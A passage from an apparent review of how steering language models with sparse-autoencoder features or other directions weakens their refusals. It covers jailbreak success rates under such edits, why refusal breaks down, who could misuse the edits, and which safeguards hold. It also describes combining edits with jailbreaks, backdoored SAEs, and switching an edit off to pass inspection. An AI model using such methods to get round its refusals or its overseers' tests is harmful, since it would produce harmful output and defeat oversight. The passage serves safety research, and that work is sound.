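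The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Korznikov and colleagues edited SAE features at one depth of the model and random directions at another. The harm from random directions depends on depth, so the rates might not be equal if both edits were made at the same depth.

A fairer comparison tested SAE features and random directions on a single request, at the same depth and strength. The SAE features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often. With 1,000 directions of each kind and rates of around 5%, a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance, but a 4-point difference probably isn't. At the weaker settings, where SAE features produced harmful answers at most 1% of the time, even a small advantage over random directions could account for most of the effect.

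SAE features may have this advantage because the model uses directions like these to carry information, so its later layers may respond to them more strongly than to random ones. This could happen even if a feature's concept had nothing to do with harm. So disturbance probably explains most of the harm in the main experiment, but one request is too little evidence to say how much choosing an SAE feature adds.

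Other work suggests that simply disturbing a model's activations can weaken its safeguards. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) added random noise to the activations of several open-weight models and found significantly more harmful output in most of them. Qwen2.5 was the notable exception, but random directions did weaken refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, so a model that withstands one kind of disturbance may not withstand another.

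Random directions can also help separate an edit's intended effect from its side effects. *CounterSteer* (2026) steers models away from following malicious instructions hidden in material they retrieve. In one test, these attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the chosen direction and 19.1% with comparable random ones, so the defense seems to depend on the choice of direction. But two of the random directions reduced the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks more than the chosen one did, which suggests that much of this loss came from disturbing the model in any direction. The test used only six random directions, too few for a statistically significant result.

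### Edits for compliance and formatting

Developers have no reason to steer a product along random directions, but they might want a model that refuses fewer harmless requests or reliably writes JSON, a standard format for structured data. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed a contrastive direction for each goal from harmless examples. Both edits worked. In Gemma 7B, for example, the refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

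Both edits also made models less safe. On 400 harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, the compliance edit raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON edit raised the rate in Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Xiong and colleagues then used existing jailbreak attacks on the edited models, where the attacker could send text but had no control over the edit. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against Llama 2 7B.

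| Attack | Requests | No edit | Compliance edit | JSON edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| B | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| C | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The result for the compliance edit is unsurprising, since the edit was meant to make the model refuse less and applied to every request, including harmful ones. The JSON result is more worrying because a preference for a data format has no obvious connection with safety.

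The JSON edit and attack A also seem to reinforce each other. The edit alone broke 11.5% of refusals and the attack alone broke 77%. If their effects were independent, the two together would succeed on about 80% of requests ($1 - 0.885 \times 0.23$), but the measured rate was almost 89%. The evidence from the other two attacks is weaker, since the rise from 10% to 14% is two more requests out of 50.

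Xiong and colleagues' main experiments had no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of the JSON effect comes from the direction itself. The 11.5% rate for JSON is higher than the rates for random directions above, but the models, requests and judges were different.

Ordinary testing might not catch these problems. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) also steered models to reduce unnecessary refusals. The edits worked and largely preserved fluency, unrelated abilities and related behaviour on standard tests. But they consistently failed to preserve related behaviour when prompts differed from those the edits were designed for. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that changing one safety behaviour routinely affects others, so edits meant to improve safety can have side effects too.

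### Why would refusal break down?

One possible cause is interference between features that have unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested this in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They paired 660 target features with features whose labels were largely unrelated, then steered along the directions of the paired features. The models' next-token predictions shifted towards words associated with the target, and the shift was larger when the two directions overlapped more. This held after they controlled for remaining similarity in meaning.

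An edit to a harmless feature could weaken refusal in the same way if its direction partly opposed a direction the model uses to refuse, but Gong and colleagues measured word predictions and did not test refusals. With another type of steering direction, the effects were about ten times larger but depended much less on how much the directions overlapped, so overlap doesn't explain all interference.

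Researchers can test the idea more directly with a refusal direction, which is found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues compared this direction with contrastive directions for various traits and opinions in six models (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026). Depending on the direction and the model, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering with a direction for a hostile opinion made the models harder to jailbreak, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests.

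Overlap with the refusal direction predicted these changes well in five of the six models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 for one attack. The attack succeeded more often with steering directions that opposed refusal and less often with those that reinforced it. The smallest model did not show this relationship. But when Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each steering direction, the effect on jailbreaks shrank by only about 15 to 25% in the five larger models, so overlap is only a small part of the cause.

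Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful SAE features with a known refusal direction and found an average cosine of 0.027, too low for similarity to that direction to serve as a warning sign. In Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. At the average cosine, an edit as long as the activation would move it along the refusal direction by less than 3% of its length. The features therefore probably don't work by pushing directly against that direction.

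Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the edits disrupt refusal while the model is still computing it. In their tests, the harm depended strongly on where in the model they made the edit, which fits the idea that refusal forms at particular stages. This would also explain why edits along random directions can weaken refusal. However, depth also affects many other things, including how many layers remain to amplify or correct a disturbance. Refusal may also depend on several directions, so an edit that barely overlaps with the best-known one could still interfere with others.

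Xiong and colleagues propose a more specific account, in which a model refuses when its activation looks harmful enough and an edit reduces the safety margin. Suppose $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and the model refuses when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is above a threshold. Adding $a\mathbf{d}$ to the activation changes this score to

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x} + a\,\mathbf{d}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + a\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

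Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5, and a harmful request scores 8. An edit that lowers the score by 2 leaves it at 6, so the model still refuses. A jailbreak that lowers it by 2 also fails on its own. Together they lower the score to 4, and the model complies. An edit can therefore pass a test on harmful requests without jailbreaks and still help an attacker. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but often raised it by more than 30 with one.

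Xiong and colleagues support their account with two measurements. Their edits changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer, where a model typically begins either a refusal or a helpful reply. On a two-dimensional map of the model's activations, the edits also moved about 60% of harmful requests into the region occupied by harmless ones. This second result is weak evidence because t-SNE, the technique that produced the map, can distort distances.

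#### Is the harm separable from the useful effect?

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) provide the strongest evidence that disturbance isn't the whole explanation. They trained a method to find the component of a steering direction that weakens refusal, while keeping the intended effect and limiting refusals of harmless requests. They then removed this component. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over three steered behaviours and seven conditions, six of which used jailbreaks.

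| Model | No edit | Original edit | Known refusal direction removed | Learned component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected edits kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, depending on the model. The edited models also resisted three kinds of jailbreak that the researchers had not used in training. An edit can therefore be strong enough to change a model's behaviour without damaging refusal.

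In both Qwen models, though, harmful requests succeeded less often with the corrected edit than with no edit. So the method removes a harmful side effect and leaves an edit that strengthens refusal, which could also compensate for damage from any remaining disturbance. Li and Kasneci tested only contrastive directions, and a similar correction might not work for SAE features, whose harm seems closer to that of random directions.

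### How far do these findings apply?

Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. Larger models were not clearly safer in these tests. Li and colleagues compared four Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were generally more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. When Korznikov and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama in random directions, at a strength chosen to maximise harm, it gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time. But the main SAE experiment covers only one dictionary in one model, and none of these studies tested a current commercial model.

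Automated judges are another source of uncertainty. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 answers produced with random directions that their judge had labelled harmful, and agreed with 94 of the labels. Correcting for the errors would reduce the 4.6% rate for random directions to about 4.3%. They did not check answers produced with SAE features. If only 80% of those the judge flagged were harmful, for example, the rate for SAE features would be 3.7%. The check also did not measure how many harmful answers the judge missed.

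*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows how a safety judge can mislead. Luo and colleagues deliberately removed groups of refusal-related features from four models. Some of these edits made the text incoherent, but a safety judge still labelled it unsafe. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, a second judge did not confirm most of the harmful answers the first had found. Korznikov and colleagues avoided the first problem by counting incoherent text as safe, but they relied on a single judge.

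The edits may also have been stronger than a developer would use. Llama's general knowledge score dropped only slightly, but that is only partly reassuring, because *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that an edit can pass the chosen capability tests and still damage abilities they don't cover. Korznikov and colleagues did get harmful answers through a public steering service at its default settings, so the problem isn't limited to extreme edits, though they tried only a handful of requests with one feature they already knew to be harmful. They also didn't measure how strong each edit had to be to have its intended effect, and a weaker edit might often have been enough.

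With most feature edits, the model complies with only a small share of harmful requests. Suppose a service uses a typical feature edit and receives a million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. At a compliance rate of 4.6%, it would give 46 harmful answers a day instead of none. Compliance also differs widely between kinds of request. In Llama, it was 13% for fraud and deception but only 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. Korznikov and colleagues also found that individual failures can be combined into an edit that weakens refusals much more broadly.

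Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers who use such edits repeat safety tests, including automated attacks, on the edited model before release and whenever the edit changes.

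## Who could misuse feature edits, and what would stop them?

People who run open-weight models on their own computers have the most freedom to misuse feature edits, but they usually have little reason to, because jailbreaks and fine-tuning tend to work better. Edits add more risk when one person edits the model and other people use it, since nothing in the conversation reveals the change. Most safeguards only work while someone other than the attacker controls the model. Once an attacker has the weights, the best remaining protection is for the model never to have learned the dangerous material.

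### What each kind of access allows

Someone who runs an open-weight model can change any activation, as strongly and as often as they like. A published SAE saves them the work of finding feature directions, but they can also compute a contrastive direction without one. The developer can't see the edit or take the model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. An attacker can fine-tune the model, undo its safety training or delete code meant to block harmful uses. According to the review, many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to do this, and the main concern is highly motivated attackers.

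Hardware is only a modest obstacle, because a model with 8 billion parameters, a common size in steering experiments, runs on one good graphics card. The model's ability is a more important limit, because an edit can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Someone who edits a model can also put it behind a website or an app, where visitors would have no way to tell that it had been changed.

Users of a hosted steering service work through the host's software. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the guide to that site's tool, explains how a user picks a model, searches for features by label, sets a strength for each one and sends a message. The site then shows the edited and unedited replies side by side. Users who sign in can also upload their own directions. They can steer only the models that the site runs for this purpose, and can make at most 240 requests an hour. The resulting maximum of 5,760 a day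 is too low for a large spam campaign but enough for someone who wants a single answer.

Neuronpedia's rules are light. Its terms of use forbid anything illegal, such as spamming the site, but its makers add that they are "not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". They also threaten to ban anyone who is abusive or harmful to other users. The operator could do more, because every request and answer passes through its service. However, anyone can also run a private copy of the platform with their own model, where the public site's limits don't apply, so those limits would stop only casual users.

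An employee of a developer may be able to edit a model far more capable than any the public can download. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had an internal interface for steering Claude 3 Sonnet, and their interpretability team had 18 members. A company's ordinary security measures, such as permissions, logs and code review, are the obstacles to this kind of misuse. They also have to prevent cruder abuses, because an employee with that much access might be able to copy the weights or fine-tune the model.

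An edit stored in a single bias vector would affect every customer without appearing in any prompt. The developer could detect it by comparing the deployed weights with an approved copy. That comparison would miss an edit made at run time, so the developer would also have to check the software that runs the model.

An ordinary user of a closed model can only send text, which changes the model's activations but doesn't let the user set a feature to a chosen value. Some role-play jailbreaks, for example, strongly activate GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. When Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude that had the Golden Gate Bridge feature boosted, the company chose the edit. A user can still benefit from someone else's edit. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the attackers only sent text, and their jailbreaks worked better because the model had been steered for another purpose.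 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, although this warning isn't specifically about feature edits.

### Public SAEs and services in late 2026

In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed SAEs for several of the best-known open-weight model families, but none for a closed commercial model. The table shows a selection.

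| Model | Who published the SAEs |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 | David Chanin |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fudan University's OpenMOSS team; EleutherAI |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire |
| Qwen (several versions) | Alibaba; David Chanin; Adam Karvonen |
| Olmo 3 7B | David Chanin |
| Olmo 3 32B | Bartosz Cywinski |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model | Andy Arditi |

One of the largest releases is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which includes SAEs trained on every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In a newsletter, Neuronpedia counts more than 64 million searchable features for these models, including features from transcoders, which are related networks that imitate part of a model's computation. Google DeepMind released the tools to accelerate AI safety research, according to its announcement, *Gemma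 Scope 2* (2025). Researchers can use them to study jailbreaks and hallucinations, and the older SAEs for Gemma 2 are still available, according to Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation.

Closing a commercial steering service doesn't withdraw the SAEs already released to the public. Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched Ember as the first hosted service of its kind, with support for Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that editing features could be significantly more powerful than prompting and fine-tuning alone. According to a February 2026 notice on the same page, the company has deprecated its SAE demo and API. But it had already released SAEs publicly, as *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains, and Neuronpedia still lists the one for the 70B model.

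Downloading an SAE carries its own risk. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who tampers with an SAE can change what an otherwise unmodified model writes.

### What do edits add to prompting and fine-tuning?

| | Prompting | Feature edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | Free on some hosted services; otherwise the hardware to run the model | Computation for training |
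| Skill | Writing a prompt | Little with existing tools, but more to find a feature that works | Some programming, or a training service |
| Data | None | None with a published, labelled SAE | Examples of the wanted behaviour, often thousands |
| Reliability | Usually the best at producing a chosen concept | Varies greatly between features | High when the examples are good |
| Loss of quality | Usually small | Grows quickly with strength | Depends on the examples |
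| Who could notice | Anyone who reads the prompts | Whoever controls the software that runs the model | Whoever compares the weights with the original |

Existing tools have removed much of the need for skill. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes its tools as free, with no need for setup or a graphics card. Xu and colleagues state that users of EasyEdit2 don't need extensive technical knowledge and can steer a model with a single example. Their package includes a library of ready-made directions, and its online demo lets users search for SAE features. To illustrate the risks, they asked Gemma-2-9B for a guide to committing arson. The unedited model refused, but the edited one agreed enthusiastically. The reply they printed contains no instructions, so it shows that the edited model stopped refusing but not that it gave usable help.

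Features can also reduce the number of examples an editor needs. For a few concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues computed contrastive directions from the same small sets of examples they had used to find features. In most cases, steering with these directions didn't change the model's behaviour as expected, even where editing the feature did. They caution that contrastive directions might work better with more data, and that they didn't compare the two methods rigorously. Training an SAE takes far more data than computing a contrastive direction, but once someone publishes an SAE, others can use it without training their own.

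Edits are much less reliable than the alternatives. In Arad and colleagues' tests, SAE steering scored only about half as well as prompting, even with carefully selected features. The gap looks larger for harmful requests. Boosting single features in Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, whereas one existing jailbreak succeeded on 77% of requests to an unedited Llama 2 7B. The models and requests differ, so the ratio means little, but someone who just wanted a harmful answer would probably try the jailbreak first.

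An attacker with the weights can use both methods together. If the jailbreak and the edit had independent effects, the chance that at least one of them worked would be

$$1 - (1-0.77)(1-0.046) \approx 0.78$$

so the edit would add only about one percentage point. But the effects aren't always independent. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, a contrastive direction for compliance raised the same jailbreak's success rate from 77% to 95%. An edit can therefore make a real difference when someone combines it with a jailbreak. Trying the jailbreak twice might help as much, since two independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time ($1 - 0.23^2$), although some requests may fail however often the attacker repeats them.

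Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad health advice weakened its refusals more than boosting the toxic persona feature did. But fine-tuning also caused many more factual errors, which could make the model's harmful answers less useful.

A loss of text quality hinders some kinds of misuse more than others. Someone who wants one scam email can generate fifty and keep the best, but an app that gives thousands of people bad advice has to sound normal in almost every answer, or its users will notice that something is wrong.

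### Is the added risk small?

Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that directly manipulating open models could bring out dangerous capabilities that the models already have, but they consider the additional risk from their method insignificant compared with standard fine-tuning. Their argument combines two claims, that edits give a model no new knowledge and that attackers already have other options.

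Fine-tuning is a greater concern than feature edits for harms that depend on rare knowledge, because only fine-tuning can add knowledge to a model. Other harms require no new knowledge. A model can already write an insecure login page or encourage someone in distress to do something dangerous, so an edit would only have to make it more likely to do so.

The second claim is convincing for someone with the weights, since that person can also fine-tune the model. It is weaker for a customer of a hosted service that offers steering but not training. That customer could still download a similar open-weight model, so the service mainly adds convenience. But if a service offered steering on a much more capable closed model, there might be no open alternative, and the added risk could be considerable.

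The opposing argument is that edits need no harmful training data and leave no trace in the prompt. The first advantage is small for an attacker with the weights, because harmful examples are easy to produce. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the wrong answers for their fine-tuning experiments. But the lack of training data matters to companies that serve models to others, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect its customers' training examples, while a steering service receives only a direction and a strength. A feature's harmless label doesn't show that an edit is safe, so the service would have to inspect the model's output instead.

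Feature edits have an advantage over jailbreaks for misuse because they leave no trace in the prompt, but fine-tuning leaves none there either. Unlike fine-tuning, an edit can be switched on or off between messages without changing the weights, so an inspector might test the model while the edit is off and find nothing wrong. Someone could do the same by swapping between two versions of a model, but an edit makes it easier.

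*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) argues that any open-weight system that its builders can easily steer is also easy for malicious people to steer. In its experiments, short additions to the prompt moved the same model both towards and away from safer behaviour. This supports the concern about steerable models in general, but it weakens the case for treating feature edits as a special danger, because the experiments changed only the prompt.

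None of the feature-editing studies discussed so far documents anyone using an edit to cause harm outside research, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has. Investigators could easily miss such a case, because a scam email, for example, doesn't show whether its author used an edited model, a jailbreak or no model at all.

### Which safeguards would still work?

The usefulness of most safeguards depends on who controls the model.

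| Safeguard | An operator controls the model | The attacker holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening outputs | Can catch overtly harmful text, whatever caused it | The attacker can leave it out |
| Withholding sensitive features | Slows down casual users | The attacker can use other directions |
| Re-testing the edited model | Can find failures that nobody intended | Nobody can require the attacker to do it |
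| Training the model to withstand disturbed activations | Might make edits less harmful | The attacker may be able to undo it by fine-tuning |
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data | Limits what any edit can bring out | Largely survives, unless the attacker supplies the knowledge |

#### Screening outputs

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that people can reverse a direction that improves safety, and recommends safeguards that process the model's output. An output filter suits this method because it doesn't need to detect the edit, which doesn't appear in the prompt. A filter on incoming prompts can still block openly harmful requests, and in Assogba and colleagues' tests, such a filter gave the highest safety scores of any defence under ordinary jailbreaks. But it wouldn't help when an edited model gives a malicious answer to an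 innocent question.

Korznikov and colleagues found that most of the answers their automated judge flagged were harmful. They didn't measure the share of harmful answers it missed, which matters more for a safeguard. Screening is also less reliable for insecure code, given the limits of static analysers.

#### Withholding sensitive features

A company that publishes an SAE could remove features with labels such as "biological weapons". The main problem is that labels are a poor guide to danger, as the tests on Llama 3.1 8B showed. A feature with an alarming label may even help a model refuse harmful requests. In one of Claude 3 Sonnet's refusals, the feature that contributed most was one that activates on descriptions of crime, violence and abuse.

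Testing each feature would reveal more than reading its label, but it would take a lot of time and computation. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 64 million Gemma 3 features would need about 20 years without a break. Testing every feature on 100 harmful requests would mean generating 6.4 billion answers, and a feature that seems safe on some requests can be unsafe on others. Withholding features would also make the SAE less useful to safety researchers, who need to study dangerous concepts as well as harmless ones.

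Withholding features wouldn't stop a capable attacker, who can train another sparse autoencoder or compute a contrastive direction. On a hosted service, withholding features limits users only if the service also refuses directions that they upload.

#### Re-testing the edited model

As Xiong and colleagues recommend, a developer that uses an edit in a product should repeat its safety tests on the edited model, with jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

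The number of tests matters too. Suppose an edited model gives no harmful answers to 100 independent test requests. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would still pass about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$), so the result can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%. On a service with 1,000 harmful requests a day, that rate would mean about 30 harmful answers. This calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers look for requests unlike the ones tested.

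Re-testing works best against accidents. It gives much less protection against a dishonest operator, who could switch the edit off during the test.

#### Training models to withstand disturbances

Developers can also train a model to keep refusing harmful requests even when someone changes its activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used an algorithm to search for activation changes that would produce harmful answers, and trained the model to answer safely despite them. The trained models became harder to jailbreak. This approach is promising because it targets the weakness that feature edits exploit, but the jailbreak tests used text attacks, so they don't show how well the models would resist a feature edit.

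Another option is to correct the edit instead of the model, as Li and Kasneci did. This helps a developer who wants a safer edit, but an attacker can use the uncorrected one. Robustness training changes the model itself, so its effects remain when someone downloads the weights, but an attacker can still fine-tune the model further or make stronger edits. The *Steerability* paper describes refusal training in open-weight models as fragile, and preventing unauthorised steering of highly capable ones as an unsolved engineering problem.

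#### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

An edit can't bring out knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this protection by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The experiment tested fine-tuning more directly than feature editing, but fine-tuning is the harder test because it can add knowledge.

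However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right documents could get help with them. Developers also cannot filter out everything that might cause harm. A model that can write a polite business email has most of what it needs to write a fraudulent one, and a model has to know something about security flaws to avoid them. Filtering therefore suits rare technical knowledge much better than general skills such as persuasion and programming.

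### Publication and responsibility

Templeton and colleagues published labels and example texts for features related to deception, scams and biological weapons. They withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer. They attribute these choices to the model being proprietary, and Anthropic keeps it closed for both safety and competitive reasons. They also left out some example texts because they were offensive or unpleasant, rather than because of misuse concerns. Keeping the model closed probably prevents more misuse than any of these omissions, because someone who can't edit Claude can do little with a feature's label.

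Researchers who work with open-weight models face a harder choice about publishing features, since readers can try them immediately. Neuronpedia's catalogue includes the features released with *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. This lets other researchers check the results but also gives everyone else access to the features.

Most ethics statements in this research acknowledge that steering is dual-use, meaning that it can help or harm. Arad and colleagues warn that people could use it to bypass safety mechanisms, amplify harmful content or reinforce biases. Xu and colleagues recommend rigorous safety inspections, but the permissive MIT licence on their software doesn't require any. By contrast, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) declares that its SAEs and evaluation code pose "no meaningful misuse risk". That declaration was written in response to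 a standard question about releases with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, and an SAE is much less dangerous than a new model. None of these statements includes a measurement of how much the release adds to what people could already do.

Current rules weren't written for feature edits. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, among other duties, and someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests that this should happen when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A feature edit uses almost no computation, so by that measure someone who boosts a villain feature in an open-weight model doesn't become the provider of the modified version, even if the edit changes almost every answer.

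Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, don't apply yet. Under these rules, someone who substantially modifies such a system takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, regardless of how much computation it used, so a feature edit could qualify. A developer that edits its own model is already the provider, so it can't avoid responsibility for the result by saying it never retrained the model. Laws against fraud or hacking can also apply to what a person does with a model's output, however they produced it.
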